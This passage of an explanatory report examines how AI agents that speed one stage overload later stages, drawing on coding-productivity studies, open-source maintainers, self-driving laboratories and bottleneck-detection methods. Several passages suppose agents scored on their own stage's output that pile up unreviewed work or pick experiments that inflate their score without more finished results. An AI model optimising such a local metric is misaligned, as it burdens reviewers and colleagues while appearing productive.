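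It is still unclear how much the lost attention matters. Reverts capture only the faults that someone notices and undoes, and they miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues say they have evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out a slow one. They also had no release records, so it is unknown how much of the doubled output reached customers. Demirer and colleagues could count releases but couldn't see who reviewed what, so neither study could link review to release.

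The company was also close to the best case for AI, with unlimited access to AI tools and plenty of new code. In repositories created since 2022, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent. In older repositories, the increase was 12 percent and could have been due to chance.

### Evidence from elsewhere

The strongest contrary result comes from an early 2025 randomized trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Beyond Code Generation* recounts that 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They expected AI to make them faster, but it made them 19 percent slower. If that held generally, there would be no coding speedup to lose in later stages. However, the tools are now long out of date, and the weak gains in He and colleagues' older repositories suggest that mature code was part of the reason for the slowdown. He and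 colleagues also cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who opened about 40 percent more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of AI use.

#### DORA's surveys

DORA, a Google research programme, is the usual source for claims about whole software organisations. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and concluded that AI makes strong organisations stronger and worsens the troubles of weak ones. According to Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, AI use was associated with higher throughput but often with lower stability, which roughly means that more changes fail after release and need urgent repair.

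That fits a pipeline in which later checks haven't kept up with earlier stages. It fits less well with He and colleagues' finding that reverts stayed flat, although a revert isn't the same as a failed release. A survey also can't establish that AI caused the failures.

The survey also covers agents less than its date suggests. In *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), Riggins, a technology journalist, says that 61 percent of the developers in the 2025 edition had never interacted with an AI agent, so that report is mostly about autocomplete and chatbots. Coelho also reports that Google has decided to stop running the survey each year, so no later annual edition will correct this. DORA has since published a guide to calculating the return on AI tools.

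#### Figures from companies

The best-known claim that AI coding assistants fail to improve an organisation's overall delivery comes from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* says that AI assistants brought 98 percent more merged pull requests while organisational delivery stayed flat. The company's 2026 update also reports gains for whole organisations, so the flat result may have reflected an early stage. Other writers sometimes mistakenly credit the 98 percent figure to DORA.

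The music service Spotify had an increase similar in scale to the one at He and colleagues' company. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that its monthly merged changes more than doubled, and that the company then reviewed its quality controls. It changed its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo bad changes. These all come after the code is written, so Spotify evidently expected the extra load there.

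#### Experienced developers

Xu and colleagues found that experienced open-source contributors shifted from writing code towards reviewing it. At the company in He and colleagues' study, by contrast, senior engineers' own output rose about as much as everyone else's, and managers' output rose the most.

Two differences between the settings could explain this. The 2021 Copilot mainly helped people write code, while the later agents could do whole tasks for experienced developers. The company could also relieve its senior staff by assigning 50% more people to review and paying for AI tools to check most of the remaining code, options that an open-source project usually lacks.

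### When the next stage belongs to someone else

A company that overloads its own reviewers eventually suffers the consequences, and the person who set the target can see the damage and act on it. McKean's delivery department, for example, belonged to the same firm as the railway cars it left part-empty. Open-source software often works differently. Anyone may send a change to a public project, and the maintainers who review it, many of them volunteers, have no control over how fast the sender's agent works.

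The five focusing steps mostly fail here as well. The constraint is easy to find because it is usually the maintainer. But subordinating everything else to it would mean slowing down agents that belong to strangers, which maintainers can't do. They can only refuse work or stop rewarding it, as the curl project did when it ended payments for security reports.

Agents' contributions can also require more review for each change a project keeps. Research cited by He and colleagues found that agent-written pull requests merge faster than people's, but that projects accept them less often. Reviewers still spend time on the rejected requests, and the senders may never notice this.

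Most of the additional commits on GitHub probably come from people who were already active there rather than from newcomers. In Demirer and colleagues' data, interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active. Because the least active had averaged 0.4 commits a week and the most active 20.7, these increases amount to about one additional commit a week per person in the first group and about 13 in the second. These figures don't measure how much checking each commit needs, and a first contribution from someone new to a project may well need far more than one from a regular contributor.

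#### Reports that turn out to be right

A report of a security flaw takes more work to review than an ordinary pull request because someone must first find out whether the flaw is real, which can waste hours if the report is convincing but false.

Even so, a larger volume of reports can be worth having. In April 2026, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and about 15% of them were real. At that share, 200 reports would include about 30 real ones, compared with 15 in 100 reports. If AI tools were behind the increase, they were helping to find twice as many flaws, which made curl's users safer. But for every 200 reports, the maintainers also had to rule out about 170 false ones, instead of the 85 they would have had at the 2025 rate.

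By those figures, the work of finding flaws gained at least as much as the stage the agents improved. Useful output and the maintainers' workload rose together, but the users got the benefit while the maintainers did the additional work with no more hours to do it in.

After a flaw is confirmed, someone still has to write a fix, have it reviewed and publish a release, and then the people who run the software have to install it. Until they do, each confirmed report is work in progress, and an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it. A security agent that scores a point for every confirmed report has no incentive to reduce that backlog, just as the writing agent had no incentive to reduce the pile of drafts. An agent that sent a tested fix with each report would save the maintainers some work, though they would still have to review the fix.

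## Automated laboratories and the queue for testing

AI can propose hypotheses, drug candidates and new materials far faster than laboratories can test them, a problem much like the one curl's maintainers face. Robots now do some of the testing in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and machines carry them out in a loop.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) breaks this loop into steps. Software works out what the results so far imply, selects the next experiments and translates them into instructions for the equipment. Robots make the samples and instruments measure them. Software then analyses the data, and the cycle repeats.

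In a laboratory, each round of experiments is supposed to build on the results of earlier rounds, whereas a document team can write its next draft without waiting for reviews of the last one. If samples queue for measurement, the agent must either wait or choose the next experiments without those results, so a queue can delay the agent's proposals or make them worse.

### Faster ideas, slower experiments

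Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. It divides research into three stages: coming up with ideas, finding the best candidate and validating it. It reports that AI agents help a lot with the first two stages but haven't sped up validation as much, and that in most fields the gap is "widening, not closing". Automated laboratories could help, but they are expensive, at an early stage and suited to only some fields. Cells would also need time to grow. Mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check a formal proof.

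Co-Scientist, Google's research agent, produced five explanations in two days for how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads resistance. Its top choice was the hypothesis that a team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working to prove. The agent saved no laboratory work in that case because the team had already done it.

This view comes from a developer that promotes its agents and wants public money for the laboratories that would test the agents' ideas. It rests on examples and staff opinion rather than measurements. Others in the field agree, though. Coley (2026), a chemical engineer at MIT, writes in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* that AI has accelerated the design of molecules, but making and testing them remains the bottleneck. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) argues that physical experiments now take up most of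 the schedule in valuable research that produces few samples. It also cites AI models that analyze X-ray measurements about 100 times faster than the standard fitting method, so analysis has sped up along with design.

In materials science, AI has identified millions of stable crystal structures, of which laboratories have made only several hundred, according to *From prediction to realization*. The rest aren't really a queue, because nobody planned to make all of them and keeping an untested prediction on a list takes almost no effort. A prediction becomes work in progress when a laboratory commits a furnace or a chemist to it.

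Better ideas can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Google DeepMind describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, in which a Stanford researcher picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of the researcher's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs is a tiny sample, but an agent that raises the success rate of each test reduces the load on the testing stage instead of adding to it. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI for scientific reasoning, says most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are limited by intelligence and not by how many experiments people can run. If so, ideas are still the bottleneck for the most important work.

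### Where the time goes

A few laboratories have published how long individual stations take, which is better evidence than general statements about validation. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) gives averages for A-Lab GPSS, a platform that makes air-sensitive materials by mixing and heating powders. The last column below is calculated from those averages, assuming that the stations run day and night and that every station except the furnaces handles one sample at a time.

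| Station | Average time | Samples at once | Most samples per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispensing powder | 19 minutes | 1 | 76 |
| Mixing | 20 minutes | 1 | 72 |
| Heating | 21 hours | 12 | 14 |
| Grinding and preparing for X-rays | 37 minutes | 1 | 39 |

Heating is clearly the bottleneck, as the paper also says, so an agent that thought of recipes more quickly wouldn't produce any more samples.

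The agent's choice of recipes could reduce output, however. The platform has two furnaces that hold six samples each, but samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating profile. If every recipe needed its own profile, the furnaces could handle only 2.3 samples a day instead of 14. An agent that chose recipes purely for their scientific promise could cause this even if every experiment was worth running.

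In other laboratories, testing a sample takes longer than making it. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (2026) describes a self-driving laboratory that Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues built at Argonne National Laboratory to find solvents in which charged battery chemicals last longer. The most stable mixtures, which are the ones they want, take the longest to test.

The researchers started with an instrument that detects the charged molecules directly, and needed four months of instrument time to study 15 combinations. They then tried nuclear magnetic resonance, with a robot to load the samples. Each reading took three to five minutes and each sample needed many readings, so they struggled to follow more than ten samples at once. Gas chromatography took 15 minutes per sample, and air leaked into the vials. They finally used plate readers, which measure how the colour of hundreds of small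 samples fades. Two of these readers raised throughput to 768 samples a week but gave less chemical detail about each sample.

The bottleneck then moved outside the laboratory to buying chemicals, which Robertson and colleagues call "the ultimate limitation of the throughput". The study involved about 150 chemicals, and the researchers had to order more than half of them, often from small suppliers, and prepare them all by hand. This is Goldratt's fifth focusing step in practice, and a faster plate reader would no longer have helped.

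When machine learning helped choose which samples to test, researchers found good solvents two to three times as fast as in a well-designed random trial. The speedup shrank as they ran out of promising chemicals, but it is one of the few measurements of how much time choosing better samples can save in testing.

*Sequential versus Manifold Bayesian Optimization under Realistic Experimental Time Constraints* (2026) models equipment that can make a batch of samples in about the time it takes to make one. Amdahl's law limits the gain here too. If measuring a sample takes four times as long as making it, and the instrument still measures samples one at a time, making ten at once speeds up the whole process by only 22 percent.

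### A scheduler that stops at drying

McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress (2026), in *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators*, describe a robotic platform at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It makes metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals built from metal atoms and carbon-based linkers. An AI agent chooses which samples to make, and a separate scheduler decides when each step happens and on which equipment. Each sample goes through these tasks, usually with several wash cycles:

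| Task | Equipment | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Dispense ingredients | Robot arm | 1 |
| React | Reactor | 30 to 2,880 |
| Wash: spin | Centrifuge | 60 |
| Wash: remove old solvent | Robot arm | 1 |
| Wash: add new solvent | Robot arm | 1 |
| Wash: shake with sound waves | Sonicator | 20 |
| Wash: rest | Rack | 1,440 |
| Dry | Reactor | 1,440 |

The reactors are eight heater blocks with four slots each. The platform uses them for the reaction at the start and for drying at the end, but a block can't do both at once. Samples that react on the same block must share a temperature and finish together, because the whole block has to cool before the arm can safely open any slot.

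The scheduler searches for start times that satisfy all these limits and finish the complete list of samples as early as possible. If C(i) is the time at which sample i finishes drying, the scheduler minimises

max C(i), taken over all the samples.

McDannald and colleagues first gave the scheduler 16 samples in four temperature groups, with three wash cycles each. It found an optimal schedule in about 28 seconds. They then supposed that, about 4.6 days into the schedule, the agent received some results and asked for 8 more samples while 8 from the first batch still needed drying. The scheduler took 1.4 seconds to schedule the remaining work and the new samples together.

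The new samples still had to go through every step, so they determined when the whole list would be finished. The older samples could dry at any time within a window of about three and a half days without changing that finishing time. The scheduler therefore rated drying them at the start of the window no higher than drying them at the end. Drying takes a day, so a sample could sit for about two and a half days for no reason.

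The researchers want those samples sooner because most of the measuring happens on other instruments after drying. The scheduler is therefore a small, documented case of a local objective. It minimises time, which is the right kind of quantity, but over too few stages, a problem Pan and colleagues call scope misspecification. Its objective neither rewards nor penalises delaying the samples.

The case is small because McDannald and colleagues spotted the problem in a planned schedule and report no experiment that it delayed. As a stopgap, a second layer of software starts each task as soon as the sample is ready and the equipment is free, so the older samples dry at the first opportunity. This software takes the order of samples on each reactor from the scheduler but mostly ignores the planned clock times. They suggest that the scheduler could eventually cover the measuring stage too.

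A delay can slow down research even if the lab finishes the same number of samples. Suppose an agent waits for all its results before choosing the next experiments, and each round takes five days. A 90-day project has time for 18 rounds. If each round takes two and a half days longer, the project has time for only 12, so the agent has six fewer chances to learn from its results.

McDannald and colleagues raise a related problem that their stopgap doesn't solve. Grouping samples by temperature gets them through the reactors faster, but processing those samples may slow the rest of the system, and they may not be the most informative ones. The scheduler treats every sample as equally valuable. It also can't give the agent an accurate estimate of how much time an additional sample would add, because that depends on everything else in the schedule, and recalculating the schedule for every possible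 choice would take far too long.

### How the choice of experiment moves the bottleneck

The agent also chooses how long each sample reacts, from half an hour to two days. That choice can determine which stage limits the laboratory's output. The simplified arithmetic below is based on McDannald and colleagues' figures, but they don't report it.

There are 32 heated slots. A sample occupies one for its reaction time, r days, and later occupies one for a day of drying. If every slot is always in use, the reactors can finish

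32 / (r + 1)

samples a day. The measuring instruments handle batches of up to 16, and the researchers expect results in about a day, so they can measure roughly 16 samples a day.

| Reaction time | Reactors can finish per day | Instruments can measure per day | Samples measured per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10.7 | 16 | 10.7 |
| 1 day | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Half an hour | 31.3 | 16 | 16 |

When the agent switches from two-day reactions to half-hour ones, the bottleneck moves from the reactors to measurement, even though the lab's equipment hasn't changed.

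If the laboratory scored the agent on samples made per day, switching from two-day to half-hour reactions would nearly triple the agent's score, but the laboratory would measure only 50% more samples. About 15 unmeasured samples would join the queue every day. Switching from one-day to half-hour reactions would nearly double the score without increasing the number of samples measured. The agent might also miss materials that form only in longer reactions.

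The rate of 16 a day is the researchers' estimate for when everything works well, not a measurement. The calculation also leaves out the time spent matching temperatures and heating the blocks. Rack space might limit output first. If each sample rests for a day in each of three wash cycles, then at 31 samples a day about 94 vials would be resting at once, by Little's law, and the rack has only "dozens" of places.

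Coley warns against scores of this kind, arguing that an autonomous laboratory's success should be measured by how much it speeds up learning rather than by how many experiments it performs. Faster learning is harder to measure, which may be why laboratories so often advertise the number of experiments. Scientific American reports, for example, that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. The company has several drug candidates in clinical trials, but no one can tell from the weekly figure how much sooner they got there.

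### The A-Lab's new materials

The best-known dispute over an automated laboratory concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) originally reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

The A-Lab takes its targets from databases of predicted materials. Models trained on the scientific literature suggest up to five recipes for each one. Robots mix the powders, heat them in four furnaces that hold eight samples each, and grind the product. An instrument fires X-rays at the powder and records the resulting pattern, which depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compares the pattern with those of known and predicted structures. If the target makes up more than half of the sample, the software counts the attempt as a success. Otherwise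 it may propose another recipe.

The researchers' models gave a different temperature for each recipe, but the researchers used the average for each target so that all its recipes could share a furnace. They gave up some fine-tuning of individual recipes to get more use out of the scarce furnaces, in line with the theory of constraints.

An X-ray scan took eight minutes. At 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day, the scans needed less than three hours of instrument time daily, so collecting the patterns wasn't the bottleneck. Interpreting them was much harder.

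Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the 43 compounds the laboratory claimed, including two made with human help, and concluded that none was new. About two-thirds were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions at random. The A-Lab's predictions had assigned each element its own positions, and X-rays can't always distinguish the two arrangements. In other samples, a mixture of known compounds better explained the X-ray pattern. Leeman and colleagues judged that automated fitting of these patterns was not yet reliable and called improving AI-assisted characterization one of the field's bottlenecks.

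In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later said they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand and confirmed 36, leaving four that X-rays alone couldn't settle. Reviewers checked this work. The corrected count is 36 of 57 targets.

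The two groups still count different things. Szymanski and colleagues accept a sample if it contains the target in either an ordered or a partly disordered form. Leeman and colleagues ask whether anyone had made the material before. The A-Lab made 36 confirmed compounds in 17 days. That is a good result if its purpose was to make predicted compounds, but if the purpose was to discover new materials, the critics count none.

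In either case, synthesis outpaced verification. No visible queue formed, because the software passed samples as fast as the robots made them. The slow checking came after publication, and outside chemists did much of it. With a queue, the laboratory could at least have seen that its checks weren't keeping up. A false success could also end work on a target too early, because the A-Lab stops once the software reports that it has made enough of the material.

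The A-Lab held samples at full temperature for only four hours, and many contained by-products, probably from incomplete reactions. Szymanski and colleagues write that longer heating, with regrinding partway through, could make the samples purer. It would also take up more furnace time. Since mixtures are harder to identify than pure samples, the short heating may have saved furnace time but lengthened the analysis, though nobody has compared the time saved with the time added.

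The 17 days aren't a reliable guide to the laboratory's long-run pace either. In a supplement to the paper, Szymanski and colleagues report that the A-Lab processed 2,455 samples over a year and a half, or about 4.5 a day, compared with 21 a day during the 17 days. The lower figure may include development and idle time. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that reports of throughput state how long a batch takes, how many devices run in parallel, and the resources used by failed attempts and retries. It also warns against dividing one laboratory's rate by another's when their workloads differ.

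### Cheaper protein

The clearest case of a gain for the whole loop comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers use remotely. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the extracted contents of cells, without growing living cells.

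GPT-5 designed plates of small reactions, robots ran them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. After six rounds in six months, the best recipe made a standard test protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the $698 for the best published recipe. The yield per litre rose by 27 percent.

The choice of objective mattered because earlier researchers had concentrated on the cost of the added chemicals, and had cut it so far that cell extract and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the total. At the old yield, free chemicals would have saved only $60 of the $698 cost per gram of protein. Smith and colleagues instead targeted the cost of the whole reaction per gram. Chemical costs fell from $60 to $26 per gram, which was only about an eighth of the total saving.

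The researchers also screened designs before they reached the robots. They had GPT-5 produce about twice as many designs as they planned to run, and software rejected any that broke the laboratory's rules. Only 2 of the 480 plates that ran had fundamental design flaws. Screening designs first is like moving quality inspection ahead of the bottleneck in Rogo's factory. When GPT-5 suggested more new ingredients than the staff could handle, they asked it to rank the ingredients and then bought the ones they could find.

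It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the agent. Between rounds, staff improved the cell extract and the DNA, and changed the stock solutions so the robots could measure them more accurately. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 also got internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. The best recipes all used less extract and DNA than the old one, but the standard protocol fixed those amounts for every recipe. No comparison team worked on the problem without GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the combined system worked, but not what the model added.

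The final test was slower than the screening, and their results didn't always match. Robots screened recipes in plates with 384 tiny wells, where less oxygen reaches the mixture. People then tested promising recipes by hand in larger tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tubes. Of the six top recipes that Smith and colleagues list, the cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the plates. An agent judged only on plate results could easily have passed over it.

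OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein in one system and that people still had to supervise the work. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on 12 other proteins, 6 reached levels that a standard test could detect. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models might design better experiments, but those experiments would still have to wait for the same incubators.

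### Waiting in a shared laboratory

At Ginkgo, the reactions were supposed to incubate for 20 hours, but some incubated for up to 30 when the cloud laboratory was busy. Unlike a document awaiting review, a chemical reaction changes while it waits, so congestion can alter the data as well as delay it. From the fourth round on, Smith and colleagues gave GPT-5 the actual incubation times so it could account for the difference. They don't report whose experiments made the laboratory busy.

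Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, expect this kind of contention to get much worse. They cite earlier work that found experiments in cloud laboratories often queue for instruments. Many laboratories also run jobs in order of arrival, which ignores the time machines need to warm up or cool down. They write that a scientist might propose a handful of follow-up experiments in a week, while an agent could produce hundreds of variants in an hour. At 200 variants an hour, one agent would need less than four hours to fill a week on Argonne's two plate readers.

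This projection assumes that the agent submits everything it generates. Yang and colleagues tested their own software on a battery experiment with six concentrations of one salt. The software saved time and materials by skipping two unnecessary measurements, but the test didn't involve many users competing for the same instruments.

A few experiments can delay other people's work if they are submitted in a bad order. Yang and colleagues note that some plate readers can take 12 hours to cool when they switch from a hot test to a cooler one. Suppose an agent submits ten short tests that alternate between hot and cool, starting with a hot one. If the laboratory runs them in order of arrival, the reader has to cool down five times, for a total of 60 hours. Running the five cool tests first avoids all five waits. If the laboratory scores the agent on the number of tests it submits, both orders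 earn the same score, even though the alternating order could delay anyone behind the agent in the queue by two and a half days.

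## How an agent could detect that it is causing a bottleneck

An agent whose score covers only its own stage needs information from outside that stage to notice that it is causing a bottleneck.

### Warning signals

The strongest warning is that the agent's own output rises while finished work doesn't, or rises much less. The agent should therefore compare the two increases. For the document team, drafts rose by 200 percent, but finished documents rose by only 25 percent, from 8 to 10 a day. The check needs only two counts, but the count of finished work is often in a release log or sales system that the agent can't read. If the team releases once a month, the comparison means little for weeks. It also misses problems that don't reduce output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests per engineer more than doubled, so this check would not have detected that each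 reviewer's load had doubled too.

A growing or ageing queue at the next stage is the next best sign. The agent needs to see the queue and the date each item joined it, though it can estimate the backlog by tracking its own drafts. For example, if it has handed over 240 drafts in ten days and received decisions on 100, then 140 are waiting. It should also track the age of the oldest draft, because a queue of steady length can still contain something nobody has opened for a month. But a backlog may come from other people's work, or from a priority rule like the one at Rogo's milling machines. Nor does the lack of a backlog prove that the workflow is working well, since the A-Lab's software passed samples as fast as the robots made them.

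Lead time reacts more slowly because the agent calculates it from each document's start and finish dates, so it can measure only documents that have finished. At the end of the tenth day, the draft leaving review has waited about 5.8 working days, while the draft the agent has just written will wait 14. Lead time can also lengthen for a good reason, because a stage that runs closer to its capacity finishes more work, although each item waits longer.

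A rising rejection rate is weaker evidence of a bottleneck, because harder topics or a stricter reviewer can also raise it. The agent needs the reviewers' decisions to measure the rate, and preferably their reasons to tell these causes apart. Overloaded reviewers may also lower the rate by approving drafts without checking them carefully. With 140 drafts waiting, a fall in quality today won't affect the rejection rate for almost three working weeks.

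The weakest signal is that a later stage is always busy while others wait. To detect this, an agent would need activity records for every stage. For human stages, that means monitoring how people spend their day, which many teams would reasonably refuse. A bottleneck should also be busy even when the agent isn't producing too much. The document team's reviewer, for example, would have a full day even if the agent slowed to 10 drafts.

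A stage can also look busy when it is only waiting. *Agar* (Deshpande, Yadwadkar and Arun, 2026) gives an example from microservices, small programs that work together as one application. A frontend service kept using its processor while it waited for replies from a slow backend. The standard scaling software adds copies of busy services, so it raised the frontend to about 18 copies but added only one copy of the backend. The slowest 5 percent of requests then took about six seconds or longer.

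### Locating the bottleneck from activity records

Factories have had to detect bottlenecks for decades. Skoogh, Thürer and colleagues (2023), in *Throughput bottleneck detection in manufacturing*, found 14 methods in the research literature. Several measure how long each station works before it has to wait.

*A Practical Bottleneck Detection Method* (Roser, Nakano and Tanaka, 2001) divides each machine's time into active and inactive periods. A machine is active when it is working, under repair or changing tools, and inactive when it is waiting for a part or for somewhere to put one. Consecutive active states count as one period, so a machine that works, breaks down and works again without waiting has a single active period. The machine with the longest average active period is the bottleneck, because other machines interrupt it least.

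The average length of a machine's active periods can distinguish machines with almost identical utilization. In a simulated line of eight machines, one was active 97 percent of the time and another 99 percent, too close to tell apart with confidence, but their active periods averaged 168 and 14,885 units of time.

An average can hide a bottleneck that moves, so Roser, Nakano and Tanaka (2002), in *Shifting Bottleneck Detection*, adapted the method to find the bottleneck at each moment. It is the machine in the longest unbroken active period at that moment. When one such period overlaps with the next, the bottleneck is shifting between the two machines. In their simulation of four machines in a row, the slowest was busy 88 percent of the time and the others 80 percent. The slowest machine was the sole bottleneck only about a third of the time and shared the role for another 29 percent, so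 an agent that checked once could easily pick the wrong machine.

The turning-point method, which Li, Chang and Ni published in 2009, uses the waiting time instead. A stage is blocked when it has finished an item and has nowhere to put it, and starved when it has nothing to work on. Stages before a bottleneck tend to be blocked and stages after it tend to be starved, so the method looks for the place where one pattern changes to the other. Write b(i) and s(i) for the shares of time that stage i is blocked and starved. As Yu and Matta (2016), in *A statistical framework of data-driven bottleneck identification in manufacturing systems*, set out the rules, a stage j in the middle of a line is the turning point if:

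- b(i) > s(i) for every stage before j;
- b(i) < s(i) for every stage after j;
- b(j) + s(j) is smaller than the same sum for the stage on either side.

Suppose the document team lets at most 20 drafts wait for review, and every task takes its usual time. Once the queue is full, the agent writes a draft in 20 minutes and then waits 28 minutes for a space in it. The last column of the table shows the figures without the limit.

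| Stage | Blocked, with limit | Starved, with limit | Average active period, with limit | Average active period, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 58% | 0% | 20 minutes | All day |
| Review | 0% | 0% | All day | All day |
| Release | 0% | 50% | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |

With the limit, both methods correctly identify review as the bottleneck. Writing is more blocked than starved, release is more starved than blocked, and review waits less than either.

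Without the limit, both methods fail. The agent never has to stop, so its active period is as long as the reviewer's. No stage is ever blocked, so there is no turning point. Skoogh and colleagues warn about this case, in which a station works all the time but only fills the queue after it. A writing agent that saves files to a folder is such a station. If it applied the active-period method to its own records, it could wrongly conclude that the team needs more writing.

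The remedy is to look at the queue as well. In the "bottleneck walk", another method that Skoogh and colleagues describe, an observer records which stations are waiting and how full the storage between them is. Full storage suggests that the bottleneck is further down the line. Whether the storage is filling or emptying is better evidence, which is harder to observe on a factory floor but easy to observe in a folder. The review queue grows by 14 drafts a day and the release queue doesn't grow, so review must be the bottleneck.

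Real records are noisy, so a week of them can satisfy these rules by chance. Yu and Matta therefore test each condition statistically and name no bottleneck if the evidence is too weak. This reduced wrong identifications in their simulated production lines. An agent should also have the option of naming no bottleneck.

### Causal profiling

Skoogh and colleagues think the best way to find a bottleneck is arguably to change a station's speed and measure the effect on the whole system, since a bottleneck is by definition the station where such a change has the largest effect. Watching the pipeline is less direct, but changing a station's speed requires an experiment, and nobody can double a reviewer's speed for a test.

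Curtsinger and Berger (2015), in *Coz*, found a way to avoid this problem in computer programs. Ordinary profilers measure where a program spends its time, which can be a poor guide to what is worth speeding up. In one of their examples, two functions run at the same time, the first for about 6.7 seconds and the second for about 6.4. Each accounts for roughly half of the work, but removing the first entirely would make the program only 4.5 percent faster, because the program would still have to wait for the second.

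The tool Coz imitates speeding up a line of code by slowing everything else. It picks the line and the amount of speedup at random, then briefly pauses all other concurrent work in proportion to the time spent on that line. It counts how often the program reaches a progress point, a place in the code that the developer has marked as the end of a unit of work, and subtracts the pauses from the elapsed time. In half of the experiments the speedup is zero, which provides a baseline.

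In principle, the same method would work on the document team. To imitate reviews that take half as long, everyone except the reviewer stops for 24 minutes during each 48-minute review. The reviewer still finishes 10 drafts in an eight-hour day, but subtracting the four hours of pauses leaves four hours of effective time. Ten documents in four hours is a rate of 20 per eight-hour day, which is what the team would achieve if reviews really took 24 minutes.

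Everyone except the agent stops for 10 minutes during each 20-minute draft, to imitate an agent that writes twice as fast. The pauses again take up four hours, and the reviewer gets through only 5 drafts in the four hours that remain. That is still a rate of 10 a day, so faster writing would not increase the number of drafts reviewed.

Curtsinger and Berger tried Coz on ferret, an image-search program with a six-stage pipeline. Coz found no line worth speeding up in the feature-extraction stage, so they moved threads, the program's parallel workers, from that stage to three others. After three rounds, feature extraction had one thread and those three stages had 20 to 22 each. The program took 21 percent less time with the same total number of threads.

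Coz can also predict that speeding up one part of a program would slow the whole program down, as can happen in a pipeline. Curtsinger and Berger call this "surprisingly common" and attribute it to contention, where the faster part interferes with work the program is waiting for. In the database SQLite, Coz predicted that small speedups to three functions would help, but speedups beyond about 25 percent would hurt performance.

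*Slowpoke* (Xie, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator ask this kind of what-if question about microservices, such as how much traffic a shop could handle if its shopping-cart service were twice as fast. According to Deshpande and colleagues, Slowpoke estimates this by slowing every other service. Their own tool, Agar, avoids such experiments by learning from past records how busy each service gets at a given load. It predicts a range instead of a single value, so any reading outside the range is a sign that the model needs retraining. In the frontend example, Agar correctly added capacity to the backend. Its approach is less disruptive for an agent with good records, but most agents inside one stage don't have records of the others.

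### A language model that looks for the limiting stage

In *SAIR*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to decide which stages of a pipeline should get more or less capacity. Each pipeline has three stages, which prepare the data, run a machine-learning model and process the results. The language model makes its decision every 30 seconds, using each stage's queue length, processor use and number of copies, along with the overall response time. It also receives examples of earlier decisions and how well they turned out.

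In 200 test cases where the researchers knew the answer, the model correctly identified the limiting stage in 172, or 86 percent, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. It found between 89 and 92 percent of the cases in which a single stage was limiting, but only 70.7 percent of those in which several stages were limiting at once. An agent that misses such a tie could speed up only one of the tied stages, and Phetmanee's theorems imply that this gains nothing.

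An agent inside one stage would probably do worse than SAIR, whose model can read every queue and adjust every stage. SAIR's reward also depends on the response time and cost of the whole pipeline. When Su and colleagues limited the model to adjusting the first stage of one pipeline, throughput fell by 2.5 percent and the response time of the slowest requests rose by 17 percent.

Even with all that information, SAIR still makes some random changes to the pipeline. These account for 15 percent of its decisions at first and gradually fall to 5 percent. Su and colleagues added them because earlier research had found that language models don't reliably explore by themselves. Their analysis also assumes that the busiest stage is the limiting one, but in *Agar* the frontend was busy without being the limiting stage.

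### The self-slowing test

The writing agent can't pause its colleagues or hire a second reviewer, but it can usually run a simple experiment by writing more slowly. This approach draws on the factory methods and Coz, though none of that research involved an agent scored by its own output.

1. The agent records a baseline. Over ten working days, it writes 24 drafts a day, the team finishes 10, and 140 drafts pile up.
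2. It predicts what a change in its speed will do, and writes the prediction down. The reviewers always had drafts waiting and still finished only 10 a day, so their capacity is about 10. If the agent cuts its speed to 12, the team should still finish 10. If finished work really depended on the agent's speed, halving it would cut output to about 5.
3. It checks the later queues. Drafts are piling up at review and nothing is piling up at release, which supports the prediction.
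4. It slows to 12 drafts a day for five working days.
5. It compares the results with the prediction. The team has still finished 10 documents a day, and the pile has grown by 10 drafts instead of 70.

The extra 12 drafts a day were therefore only adding to the queue. The agent may still be useful, because the test compared only 12 and 24 drafts a day.

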